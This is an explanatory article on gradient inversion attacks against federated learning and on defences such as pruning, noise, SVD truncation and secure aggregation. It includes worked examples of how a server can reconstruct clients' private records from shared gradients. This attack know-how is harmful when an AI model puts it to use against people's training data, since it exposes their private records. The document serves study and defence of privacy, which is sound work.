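# Why transforming gradients before sharing them does not give differential privacy

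## What a shared gradient reveals about the training data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Hospitals can use it to build a shared model without pooling patient files, and Google uses it for its phone keyboard. The participants, or clients, keep their records and send a central server only the model changes computed from those records. These changes are often unsafe to share, though most people in the field assumed for years that they were safe. Under the right conditions, whoever runs the server can use the changes to reconstruct the records.

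Clients can try to protect their training data by altering gradients before sending them, for example by rounding or rescaling them, and checking that known attacks now fail. Or they can use differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of randomness so that no single record can much change the probability of anything the server might receive. To compare these defenses, it helps to know exactly what an unprotected client leaks and how.

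### Training without collecting the data

A neural network uses a long list of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into a prediction. A loss function L measures how wrong the prediction is on a given record. The gradient of the loss is a list of the same length as the weights, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as the corresponding weight increases. Training repeatedly computes the gradient and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

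Federated training runs in rounds. The server sends the current weights to some of the clients, each client uses its own records to compute a reply, called an *update*, and the server averages the updates into a new model. The content of an update depends on the protocol, as *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024) explains. Under FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent), a client sends one gradient, averaged over a batch of its records. Under FedAvg (federated averaging), it takes several training steps and sends its new weights. The server can subtract the old weights from these to get the accumulated change, but not the individual steps.

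Most of the research assumes an honest-but-curious server, whose operator follows the protocol and sends out the genuine model but studies the updates that clients send back. The operator knows the architecture and weights because the server distributed them, and can see each client's update separately unless the clients use cryptography to hide all but the sum. A malicious server sends out weights or an architecture altered to make the clients' data easier to extract.

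Attacks also differ in their other assumptions, which Du and colleagues rank on a scale from 0 to 5. The scale starts with what any server has, such as the update, the model and general facts about images (neighbouring pixels tend to look alike). Knowledge of how the clients' data are distributed ranks higher, followed by details of the clients' training settings. Malicious behaviour ranks highest, and Du and colleagues consider it unrealistic because clients could detect it. Readers need to know where each attack falls on this scale to make sense of differences in success rates.

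### Reading a record out of one layer

In the simplest case the attack is a division. A fully connected layer computes z = Wx + b, where x is the input, W holds the weights and b is a list of constants, the biases. Take a single neuron of that layer with two inputs:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

If b goes up by a tiny amount, z goes up by the same amount. If w₁ goes up by that amount, z goes up by x₁ times as much. The chain rule of calculus then gives

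∂L/∂b = ∂L/∂z  and  ∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂z) · x

so the weight gradient is the bias gradient times the input. Suppose the private record is x = (2, 5) and the bias gradient is 0.3. The weight gradient is (0.6, 1.5). The server receives 0.3 and (0.6, 1.5), divides the second by the first, and has (2, 5). It needs no label for this, no knowledge of the later layers, and no idea of what the data ought to look like.

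The division requires a non-zero bias gradient. Many networks pass z through a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and a neuron whose z is negative has a gradient of zero, so the server can't recover the input from it. But a layer may have a thousand neurons, and the server needs only one with a non-zero gradient to recover a single record. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) proved more generally in *Inverting Gradients* that if only fully connected layers precede a layer with biases, the gradients uniquely determine a single input, as long as each of those layers has at least one non-zero derivative at its output.

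With a batch of records, the division gives a blend of them. If a second record, (4, 1), has a bias gradient of 0.1 at the same neuron, the weight gradients sum to (1.0, 1.6) and the bias gradients to 0.4. Dividing gives (2.5, 4), which is three quarters of the first record plus one quarter of the second. (Averaging instead of summing halves both totals, so the quotient doesn't change.) If the second bias gradient were −0.1, the quotient would be (1, 7), which does not lie between the two records. The coefficients would be 1.5 and −0.5, which still sum to one, so the quotient is still what mathematicians call an affine combination of the records. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) uses this property to narrow an attacker's search.

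Mixing several records in one gradient protects them less than it seems to, because each neuron's gradient mixes the same few records differently. *SPEAR* (Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues, 2024) expresses the weight gradient of a batch as a product of two matrices, one of which is the batch itself. The ReLU leaves many zeros in the other matrix, and the attack uses those zeros to separate the records.

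### Searching for data that fit

Most image networks begin with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture. Division at a later, fully connected layer then returns that layer's input and not the picture. The general attack, gradient inversion by matching, works by search instead. In the version that Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, introduced, the attacker makes up a random input x′ and label y′ and runs them through the client's model to get a dummy gradient. The attacker then measures how far this is from the observed gradient g, adjusts x′ and y′ to shrink the gap, and repeats. Ordinary training holds the data fixed and changes the weights; here the weights stay fixed and the data change. The objective is a squared distance:

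minimise over x′ and y′:  ‖∇L(x′, y′) − g‖²

Zhu and colleagues used shared gradients to recover small photographs almost pixel for pixel and, from a language model's gradients, sentences nearly word for word. The conditions favored the attacker because the weights were random and the batches held at most eight images. The method also needs a smooth network, so they replaced the ReLUs with a smoother function.

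*iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed that an attacker can work out a single record's label directly from its gradient, without searching for it. With the usual classification loss, the gradient at each output is the predicted probability of that class, minus one for the true class, so only the true class has a negative entry.

Geiping and colleagues then changed the objective itself. They argued that the length of a gradient mostly reflects how well the model already fits a record, while its direction carries the information about the record's content. So they compared directions only, using cosine distance, and added a prior, meaning a term that favours plausible images:

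minimise over x′:  1 − ⟨∇L(x′, y), g⟩ / (‖∇L(x′, y)‖ · ‖g‖) + α · TV(x′)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which equals one when they point the same way, whatever their lengths. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so penalises speckle, and α sets the weight of that penalty. On a trained network of 18 layers, going back to squared distance cut reconstruction quality from 20.1 to 15.1 decibels (higher means closer to the original), while removing the TV term lowered it by only about 0.2. The new attack recovered recognisable full-size photographs from a trained network of 152 layers. When it was given the averaged gradient of 100 small images, most of the reconstructions were unrecognisable, but a handful could still be recognised.

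Some of this success depended on assumptions that favoured the attacker. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, found that the attack's code used the true labels. It also used the means and variances that the private batch produced inside the network, which clients do not need to send. Without those statistics, the attack no longer recovered a recognisable image of a single high-resolution photograph.

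### What inversion can do in 2026

Both objectives are now mainly of historical interest as attacks, though Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, still define the problem by the squared distance. The most striking recent results use division again. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, find a neuron that only one record activated and recover that record by division. They then compute the record's contribution to every other neuron and subtract it. This often leaves another neuron with the contribution of only one record, so they can repeat the process. With this method, an honest-but-curious server exactly recovered 99.7% of the photographs in an ImageNet batch of 64, along with their labels. It recovered 94.7% of a batch of 128 and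 17.5% of a batch of 256. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it recovered less than 2% of a batch of 128. These experiments all used a two-layer network with random weights and a single FedSGD round.

Shared gradients expose text too. Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, attacked GPT-J-6B, a language model with six billion parameters, using gradients averaged over 16 texts. The recovered text scored 76 for long film reviews and 93 for short ones on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the original wording reappears in the right order, with 100 for a perfect match. The attack still recovered some meaningful text from batches of 128, and under FedAvg. With numerical tables, an attacker must also tell whether a reconstruction is correct, which is hard because wrong numbers look much like right ones. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, solved this with an algebraic test that certifies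 each recovered row, but their attack needs a malicious server.

Du and colleagues judged gradient inversion in practical systems to be "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that matching attacks become less effective with larger batches, higher-resolution images, deeper networks, trained weights and several local steps. In one comparison, a single image was harder to recover from the gradient of a 50-layer network than a batch of 64 was from that of an 18-layer network. These findings are fair for the attacks tested, and real deployments tend to have the features that hinder an attacker.

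In 2024, Du and colleagues wrote that analytic methods let an honest-but-curious server reconstruct only a single image, and only from a shallow model. The 2026 attack also targets a shallow model, but it reconstructs about 121 of 128 images. How much a given deployment leaks seems to depend heavily on its first layer, batch size and number of local steps, and on the attacks that exist at the time.

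### What the attacker wants, and how to score it

Reconstruction is the most ambitious goal an attacker can have. In membership inference, the attacker already holds a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data, which matters if the data came from a cancer clinic, for example. In property inference, the attacker tries to learn whether a batch has some sensitive characteristic, such as the gender of the people in it, even when the model's task has nothing to do with gender. Zhu and colleagues note that earlier researchers had trained classifiers directly on gradients for both purposes. They also describe a simpler leak in language models. The layer that stores a vector for each word has non-zero gradients only for words that occurred in the batch, so the server can list those words without reconstructing a sentence.

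An attacker who can reconstruct a record exactly also knows that it was in the training data. The reverse is not true, so a defence that turns every reconstruction into noise may still leave membership easy to infer.

The usual scores for reconstruction compare the attacker's output with the true record. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared differences between corresponding pixels, and a lower MSE means a better attack. The decibel figures above are peak signal-to-noise ratios, which express MSE on a logarithmic scale. For pixel values between 0 and 1, an MSE of 0.01 is 20 decibels. MSE is easy to compute but sometimes misleading. If an attack reconstructs a face perfectly but shifts it a few pixels to the left, the error can be large even though the person has lost their privacy. Similarly, Geiping and colleagues found that reconstructions from a trained network looked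 better than those from an untrained one but scored worse.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) is meant to fix this by running both images through a neural network and comparing the internal features, which matches human judgement more closely. A lower score again means the images are more alike. *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2022) still found it unclear whether some attacks had succeeded, because a reconstructed image can differ from the original in its pixels and still reveal what the original showed.

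Membership inference needs a different measure of success. The attack scores each candidate record and flags those above a threshold as members. The true positive rate is the share of actual members it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. Researchers often report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, to see how many members an attacker can identify while wrongly flagging almost no one else.

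If an attack on 10,000 members of the training set and 10,000 non-members identifies 100 of the members with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, its accuracy is 50.25%, barely above chance. But at a false positive rate of 0.1%, its true positive rate is about 1.1%, eleven times what random guessing would achieve.

### The question of the transformed update

A client can transform its gradient g before sending it. Yue and colleagues write φ for this transformation, so the server receives φ(g). Ren and Zhang also describe pruning, masking and added noise as different choices of one function acting on the gradient. If φ(g) = g, the client has no protection. Sending φ(g) = 0 whatever the data reveals nothing, but then the client doesn't contribute to the model.

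Between these extremes, φ(g) can look very different from g and still reveal the data. Suppose φ multiplies every entry by ten. The server now receives 3 and (6, 15), and dividing the second by the first still returns (2, 5). The cosine distance between g and φ(g) is zero. Whether φ(g) hides the data depends on what the attacker knows, including whether the attacker knows φ. It also depends on whether "hidden" means that the picture comes out blurred or that nobody can tell if the record was there at all.

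## The case for transforming gradients

Training needs much less information from a gradient than an attack does. The gradient only has to move the model towards lower loss, and random errors in it tend to cancel out over many clients and rounds. An attacker who wants one particular photograph has to extract it from a single update, where the errors have not cancelled out. Researchers who favour transforming gradients think a client can exploit this difference by sending what training needs and little else. In *SVDefense*, Luo, Yau and Song (2025) aim to "preserve information critical for model training while suppressing sensitive information leakage".

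Proponents of transforming gradients argue that gradients contain more information than training needs, that clients can remove the excess with little loss of accuracy, that known attacks then fail, and that the noise required for differential privacy reduces accuracy too much.

There is good evidence that training can do without much of the gradient. In *Enhancing Privacy in Federated Learning via Dual Obfuscation of Gradients*, Itabashi, Sawada and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier with five clients, each of which set a random 80% of its gradient entries to zero before sending them. The model reached 98.32% accuracy, compared with 98.44% when the clients sent everything. It had already learned from a much larger set of images, which probably made the task easier. Ren and Zhang point out that if a client keeps only the largest entry, training becomes coordinate descent, a classical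 method that changes one parameter at a time and still reaches the minimum of a convex (bowl-shaped) loss.

Reconstruction attacks seem to be more fragile. Sotthiwat, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Safeguarding Federated Learning from Data Reconstruction Attacks via Gradient Dropout* that reconstruction needs a consistent match across all the entries of a gradient, so replacing some of them with noise can leave an attacker with many plausible reconstructions.

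Critics of differential privacy object that it has to protect every possible record from every possible attacker. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) write in *CENSOR* that "achieving these worst-case guarantees often requires substantial additive Gaussian noise to the gradient". This noise lowers the model's accuracy, and if real attackers are weaker than the worst case, much of that loss is unnecessary.

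### The main transformations

*Gradient obfuscation* is any change a client makes to an update in the hope of hiding the data, without a proof that it does. The simplest kinds act directly on the numbers in the gradient. The earlier record (2, 5) has a bias gradient of 0.3 and weight gradients of 0.6 and 1.5, so its whole gradient is g = (0.3, 0.6, 1.5). The last column of the table shows the result when an attacker divides the weight gradients by the bias gradient without allowing for the transformation.

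| Transformation | What the client sends for entry gᵢ | What it discards | Update sent | Division returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | +1, −1 or 0, according to the sign of gᵢ | All magnitudes | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Top-k pruning, k = 2 | gᵢ if it is among the k largest in size, otherwise 0 | Small entries | (0, 0.6, 1.5) | No answer |
| Quantisation, step s = 0.5 | s · round(gᵢ / s) | Detail finer than the step | (0.5, 0.5, 1.5) | (1, 3) |
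| Norm clipping, bound b = 1 | gᵢ · min(1, b / ‖g‖) | The gradient's length, if above b | (0.18, 0.37, 0.91) | (2, 5) |
| Squashing | tanh(gᵢ) | Nothing, in exact arithmetic | (0.29, 0.54, 0.91) | (1.84, 3.11) |

Clipping doesn't change the gradient's direction, so it doesn't stop division or an attack that compares directions. Dividing the gradient by its norm always discards the length, but it keeps the direction too, so it doesn't stop these attacks either. Applying tanh makes the division give the wrong result, but a server can invert tanh and recover (2, 5). The pruned update still contains 0.6 and 1.5, which are in the same ratio as 2 and 5.

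Sign, tanh, clipping and division by the norm are all forms of *nonlinear rescaling*, which means they do not preserve sums. If two clients have entries of 3 and −1, the signs add up to 0, but the sign of the total is 1. The server needs the average of the clients' gradients, so these transformations can distort training as well as hide data.

Other methods act inside the network, before the gradient exists. Soteria, a defence from 2021, alters the features r that enter one fully connected layer. Zhang and colleagues write its objective as

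maximise over r′:  ‖X − X′‖₂  subject to  ‖r − r′‖₀ ≤ κ

Here X is the true image, X′ is the image an attacker would recover from the altered features r′, and the second expression counts how many features changed. Soteria therefore looks for a few changes that spoil the reconstruction as much as possible. Zhang and colleagues note that in practice it deletes selected entries from one layer's gradient. The other layers' gradients are shared unchanged, and Sotthiwat and colleagues found that an attack that ignored the protected layer could still recover images.

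PRECODE inserts a random step just before the output layer. The network computes a mean μ and a spread s for its features, and the output layer receives

z = μ + s ⊙ ξ,  with ξ drawn from N(0, I)

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The gradient now depends on a random draw that the server does not see. PRECODE deletes nothing from the gradient, but makes it a less exact function of the input.

A client can also choose its batches so that the gradients of several records mix at each output. *Enhancing Privacy against Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Eloul, Silavong and colleagues, 2022) starts from the same property of the classification loss that reveals a single record's label. In an untrained model with many classes, the gradient at output j is close to −1 for a record of class j and close to zero for any other record, so if every record in a batch has a different label, division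 at each output returns a nearly clean copy of one record. Eloul and colleagues proposed filling batches with records of the same class, or training with squared error, so that each output mixes several records. They reported almost no loss of accuracy. Gaussian noise stopped the division only at a standard deviation above about 0.01, which they expected to affect training "drastically". More recent attacks such as SPEAR can separate some mixed batches, so this defense protects less than it did in 2022.

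### Defences that put noise where it does less harm

Several newer proposals use a lot of randomness, but try to keep it away from the part of the gradient that training needs. CENSOR goes furthest and discards the gradient's direction altogether. For each layer of the network, the client

1. computes the true gradient g and draws a random vector r of the same size;
2. removes the part of r that points along g, leaving o = r − (⟨r, g⟩ / ⟨g, g⟩) · g, which is at right angles to g;
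3. rescales o to the length of g.

The client applies the result to its own copy of the model and measures the loss on its own data. It makes 20 attempts and sends the result with the lowest loss. A network with millions of weights has a vast number of directions at right angles to any gradient, and Zhang and colleagues argue that the choice of one reveals a negligible amount.

They tested CENSOR on single images, which are the easiest to attack. One attack, GIFD, searches the images that a pre-trained generator can produce. Its reconstructions of ten ImageNet photographs averaged 21.4 decibels with no defence, 20.6 against Soteria and 13.3 against CENSOR. In a separate run with 100 clients, a model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, reached about 86% accuracy with or without CENSOR.

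It's hard to see how a model could learn from updates orthogonal to the gradient. A small orthogonal step leaves the loss unchanged to a first approximation, and Ren and Zhang prove that with a convex loss such a step can never reduce it. They also report an error in CENSOR's defence function that leaves the protected gradient pointing partly along the true one. When they corrected it, they found that training could fail. In the published pseudocode, the client also sends its original gradient, unprotected, if none of the 20 attempts lowers the loss. Zhang and colleagues intend CENSOR for the first few epochs, when they found attacks most successful, so ordinary training afterwards may account for some of the final accuracy. The 86% figure is therefore weak evidence that orthogonal updates are harmless.

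Ren and Zhang's own defence, NODE (near orthogonal gradient projection), keeps the gradient and adds noise at right angles to it. The client computes o as in CENSOR's second step, then sends

g′ = g + tan θ · ‖g‖ · o / ‖o‖

The angle between g′ and g is always θ. Ren and Zhang recommend a cosine of 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees, which makes the noise roughly ten times as long as the gradient. Even so, the part of g′ that lies along g is exactly g, and the noise averages to zero. The noise also shrinks with the gradients. Ren and Zhang contrast this with DP-SGD, the standard way to train with differential privacy. DP-SGD clips each record's gradient to a fixed length and adds noise scaled to that length. Its noise therefore stays the same size as the gradients become small, and dominates them late in training.

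Gradient Dropout scatters its noise over the entries. For each entry, the client sends

gᵢ / p  with probability p, and otherwise a random draw from N(0, σ²)

Dividing by p makes up for the missing entries, so on average the client still sends gᵢ. Sotthiwat and colleagues reported about 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for p between 0.6 and 0.8, against 89% with no defence. They scored attacks by structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. CI-Net, an attack that generates the reconstruction with a neural network, scored 0.986 on single ImageNet photographs with no defence and 0.024 against Gradient Dropout.

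Itabashi and colleagues combine random zeroing with scrambled training images. Before training, each client shuffles the blocks of an image, then the smaller blocks inside each block, then the pixels and colour channels inside those. The client uses new keys for every image and every epoch and never has to share them. An attacker who inverts the gradient recovers a scrambled image.

Scrambling all blocks lowered accuracy from 98.44% to between 50% and 53%, depending on how many gradient entries the clients also set to zero. Scrambling half of them lowered it to about 89%, but an attack could then recover recognisable regions of the images if the clients zeroed very few entries. The tests used only one attack, APRIL, which targets vision transformers, on 16 images. Zeroing a substantial share of the entries already disrupted APRIL with almost no loss of accuracy, so on this evidence scrambling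 gives up much accuracy to guard against any stronger attack there may be. Itabashi and colleagues do not claim an "absolute security guarantee".

### Defences that change what the client shares

SVDefense cuts information out without relying on random noise. Luo and colleagues first studied five earlier defences and concluded that a lasting one should alter every entry of the gradient, irreversibly. Their tool is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a layer's gradient matrix W as a sum of simple patterns, each a column times a row:

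W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ,  with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ

The client keeps the first k patterns and drops the rest, choosing the smallest k for which

(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) > T

The threshold T sets how much of the gradient's energy survives. Luo and colleagues found that clients with very uneven class sizes were easier to attack, so SVDefense uses their singular values to give them a lower T. It also weights the gradient before truncation, to preserve the parts that matter most for accuracy, and weights each client's layers when the server combines them.

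Truncation also saves bandwidth. For a layer of 1,000 by 500 weights with k = 10, the client sends 15,010 numbers instead of 500,000. Luo and colleagues report better accuracy and stronger protection than earlier defences on images, activity recognition and spoken keywords, and they ran the system on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi. But how much truncation removes depends on the data. In a fully connected layer, a single record's weight gradient (bias gradients times input) is one pattern, so plain truncation keeps all of it.

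HyperFL++, the framework of Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, withholds the classifier's gradient completely. Each client splits its model into a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of features, and a classifier, which turns the features into a label. A second network, called a hypernetwork, generates the feature extractor's weights θ from a private list of numbers v:

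θ = h(v; φ)

In this formula φ stands for the hypernetwork's own weights. The client trains the classifier for one epoch, then trains φ and v for several more with the classifier fixed. It sends only φ to the server, which averages the clients' versions and returns the result. Hypernetworks are large, so Guo and colleagues compress each row of φ into two short lists whose products reproduce the full row.

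Guo and colleagues aim to break "the direct connection" between clients' data and what they share. They attacked 50 images one at a time with the direction-matching method of Geiping and colleagues. The quality of the reconstructions fell from 16.2 decibels under ordinary federated averaging to 8.3 under HyperFL++ for CIFAR-10 images, and from 32.6 to 8.9 for handwritten characters. They also report higher accuracy than federated averaging in most settings. Part of that gain probably comes from fitting a classifier to each client's own data, since other personalised methods also beat the shared model in their tests.

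### Accuracy against noise

Ren and Zhang compared several of these defences under one set-up, so their figures are more useful than the separate results in each paper. Three clients trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, with batches of 16 and one local step per round. The network used smooth sigmoid functions, which make it easier to attack. Of the five attacks they ran, CI-Net was the most successful against the undefended model.

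| Defence | Test accuracy | SSIM of CI-Net's reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.99 |
| Pruning at a rate of 0.9 | 89.7% | 0.85 |
| Soteria | 89.2% | 0.41 |
| Gradient Dropout, p = 0.3 | 87.8% | 0.16 |
| DP-SGD, noise scale 0.001 | 87.1% | 0.94 |
| DP-SGD, noise scale 0.004 | 85.1% | 0.29 |
| NODE, cosine 0.2 | 90.3% | 0.24 |
| NODE, cosine 0.1 | 89.3% | 0.08 |

The attacks reconstruct data less well under NODE than under either level of DP-SGD noise, and NODE lowers accuracy by about two points instead of four to six. These results look like a strong case for transformation, but all five attacks are older than NODE. An attacker who knew about NODE could look for data whose gradient makes the correct angle with the update.

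Differential privacy looks even worse in other comparisons. Sotthiwat and colleagues reported that DP-SGD reached only 72% accuracy with a noise standard deviation of 0.005, and 60% with 0.01, but they ran it without clipping. One record could then change the gradient by any amount, so no fixed level of noise gives a guarantee. The runs therefore measured the loss of accuracy from noise without the privacy protection that should accompany it. Gradient Dropout lowered accuracy by only about three points when it replaced nine tenths of the entries with noise of standard deviation 0.005, whereas adding noise of that size to every entry lowered it by 17. The amount of noise can hardly explain this gap, so some other difference between the two set-ups is probably responsible.

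Guo and colleagues did set a privacy budget, with ε = 4 (smaller values give a stronger guarantee). With 20 clients and CIFAR-10, three differentially private methods reached 29%, 51% and 52% accuracy, far below the 70% for ordinary federated averaging. However, they used methods meant to hide a client's whole dataset and applied the protection before the server combined the updates, which is a demanding way to use these methods with so few clients.

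### What the theorems cover

Several of these papers prove theorems, mostly about training. Ren and Zhang prove that NODE reaches the same final loss as undefended training when the loss is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature never falls below some positive constant. Sotthiwat and colleagues bound how far Gradient Dropout can push the weights from the path they would otherwise follow. For a strongly convex loss, the expected squared gap stays below (1 − p)²σ² / 2μ, where μ measures the curvature. For smooth losses in general, including those of many neural networks, their bound grows exponentially with training time. Guo and colleagues show that HyperFL++ approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, at a rate comparable to federated averaging's.

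These are convergence proofs, and they establish that the model still learns. A client that sent its gradient unaltered would satisfy them too.

Two of the papers also offer what they call safety guarantees, which rest on distance. Sotthiwat and colleagues prove that if p is small enough, the expected squared distance between the true gradient and the one sent exceeds a chosen threshold. Ren and Zhang prove that any data whose gradient exactly equals the altered gradient g′ must lie at least

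‖g′ − g‖ / l

from the true data, where l limits how quickly the gradient can change as the data change. The trouble is that a large distance does not stop an attacker from undoing the change, as with multiplying g by ten. Sotthiwat and colleagues also prove a version for cosine similarity, but sending −g gives the lowest possible cosine and division still returns (2, 5). Distance bounds protect against an attacker who takes the altered gradient at face value.

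Ren and Zhang go further and state that, if no record's gradient is too large compared with the average, NODE has the same differential privacy budget as DP-SGD. Their proof matches the size of NODE's noise to the size of DP-SGD's. It does not compare the probabilities of the outputs on two datasets that differ in one record, which the definition of differential privacy requires. Sotthiwat and colleagues show that the noise and the real entries in Gradient Dropout have similar distributions, but add that "formal indistinguishability is not claimed". For HyperFL++, Guo and colleagues argue that a server without the classifier would have to search for the image and the feature extractor's weights together. They consider this practically impossible, but give no lower bound on how hard it is.

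### How much production systems leak

Transforming gradients might still be enough in practice if the attacks it has to stop are weak. *More Than Enough Is Too Much* (Wang, Hugh and Li, 2024) argues that published attacks pose only "a limited degree of threat to the privacy of raw data" in production systems, because researchers test them in conditions that those systems rarely meet.

The success of these attacks depends heavily on the network's starting weights. Wang and colleagues found that the code for the original matching attack, and for several later ones, set the weights to random values between −0.5 and 0.5. PyTorch, the software that most of these researchers use, draws them from a much narrower range by default, about ±0.05 for a layer with 400 inputs. The wider range produces more informative gradients. With PyTorch's default weights the recovered images were noisy, and with a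 pre-trained model Wang and colleagues could hardly recognise them. Production systems often start from a pre-trained model, and even one that starts from scratch soon moves past its initial weights. Zhang and colleagues found that most attacks succeeded only in the first few epochs. The one exception produced sharp pictures later in training, but they showed a typical member of the class, such as a generic bird, rather than the client's photograph.

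Production clients also take many steps before they reply. A client with n records, batches of size B and E passes over its data takes about E · n / B steps. In one of Wang and colleagues' training runs, with 500 images, batches of 32 and five passes, that is roughly 80 steps. To imitate these steps, an attacker has to know the learning rate, the batch size, the number of images and settings such as momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Just two local steps visibly weakened the attacks. With a single step on a batch of 16, the direction-matching attack reconstructed one image.

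Wang and colleagues concluded that a light defence should be enough, and built one called OUTPOST. At local step i it alters the gradient with probability 1 / (1 + βi), so that the early steps, which they consider the riskiest, get the most protection. When it alters a gradient, it sets the smallest 80% of entries to zero, then adds Gaussian noise to the 40% of entries whose weights it estimates to be most important. Layers whose weights are more spread out get more noise, because they were found to leak more. OUTPOST reduced accuracy by 3.28% on handwritten characters and 2.19% on CIFAR-10, and increased training time by less than 4%. Wang and colleagues prove that training with it converges if the loss is strongly convex.

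OUTPOST did much worse in Ren and Zhang's tests, with 61.7% accuracy and a CI-Net similarity score of 0.94. The accuracy may have been poor because their clients took one local step per round and OUTPOST always alters the first step. This does not explain why CI-Net still recovered the images.

The realism argument still holds fairly well for images. The 2026 attack that recovered nearly all of a batch of 128 photographs also used random weights and a single step, so Wang and colleagues' objections apply to it. They apply less well to text, where an attack has recovered some meaningful passages after several local steps. The argument is also weaker for clients that join in the first rounds with only a handful of records, and there will always be some.

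The argument also weakens the evidence for the defences. Wang and colleagues tested OUTPOST's protection under conditions they call "completely unrealistic", because the attacks worked well enough to test a defence only under those conditions. If an attack recovers almost nothing from an undefended production system, its failure against a defended one doesn't show that the defence had any effect.

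## The case for averaging, and where it stops

Clients may not need to transform their gradients if the server only ever sees an average. Training requires only the average, and with thousands of clients, each contributes a tiny part of it. In *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) divide the expected privacy benefit into two claims. The first, "privacy by aggregation", is that averaging smooths out whatever a single update could reveal. The second, "privacy by shuffling", is that if something sensitive survives in the average, nobody can tell which client it came from.

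Both claims depend on *secure aggregation*, cryptography that lets the server compute the sum of the updates without access to any individual update. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number for every entry of the update, which one client adds and the other subtracts. If two clients have entries of 3 and −1 and agree on 50, they send 53 and −51, and the server adds these to get 2. Real protocols must also handle clients that drop out partway through a round, because the random numbers they shared with other clients no longer cancel. The protocol in *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation With Heterogeneous Client Quantization* (2026) tolerates up to a set number of dropouts and a set number of colluding clients, and lets clients round their updates to different precisions.

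These protocols guarantee that the server learns nothing about the updates beyond their sum, but they don't limit what the sum reveals. Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, point out that many papers nevertheless assume strong privacy within a single round, without a formal analysis. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) says aggregated gradients "obscure individual contributions", but also treats secure computation without added noise as having an effectively infinite ε, which means no differential privacy guarantee.

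### One share in n

Averaging gradients reduces the effect of any one of them on the result. If one of n gradients changes from g to g′, their mean changes by (g′ − g) / n. When no gradient is longer than 1, the mean can change by at most 2/n, which is 0.2 for ten records and 0.0002 for 10,000. Differential privacy also relies on this, because it requires less noise when the largest possible change is smaller.

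Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, turned this intuition into a theorem. They measured leakage by mutual information, which is how much seeing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, on average. For one round of FedSGD with N clients and batches of B records, they proved that the sum leaks at most

c · d / ((N − 1) · B) + (d / 2) · log(N / (N − 1))

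about any one client's update. Here c is a constant and d is the number of independent directions in which gradients vary. Both terms shrink roughly as 1/N. When 20 clients trained a small image network on CIFAR-10, the estimated leakage was below 5% of the information in a client's batch, although it grew with the number of rounds.

This is the best evidence for averaging, but 5% of the information in a batch of photographs can be a lot, since whether a given person was in the batch is a single bit. The bound also grows with d. With 1,000 clients and 10,000 directions, its second term alone allows about 7 bits per round, enough to pick out one candidate from more than a hundred. The bound is only an upper limit, so the true leakage may be much smaller. But mutual information is an average, so an unusual client can leak far more than a typical one. The proof also assumes that all clients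 draw their data from the same distribution, so it does not cover clients whose data differ systematically from the rest.

### Subtracting the crowd

Suppose three clients hold one record each. The first client's record is again (2, 5), with gradient (0.3, 0.6, 1.5), and the other two clients have gradients (0.1, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.6). The server sees only the sum, (0.6, 1.6, 2.2). Dividing its last two entries by the first gives about (2.67, 3.67), which matches none of the three records. But if the attacker knows the other two gradients, subtracting them from the sum leaves (0.3, 0.6, 1.5), and the same division gives (2, 5).

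The same works for a mean of any size:

gₙ = n · mean − (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ₋₁)

Averaging scales each client's gradient by 1/n, but the attacker can undo this by multiplying the average by n, so averaging over a million clients protects the last client no better than averaging over three.

An attacker rarely knows every other contribution, but partial knowledge also helps. Elkordy and colleagues consider a server that pools information with some of the clients, and many protocols assume that up to half of the clients may collude like this. The server can subtract the colluders' updates from the total, leaving the sum of the rest. Averaging therefore hides a client's update only among those of the honest clients, however many clients take part.

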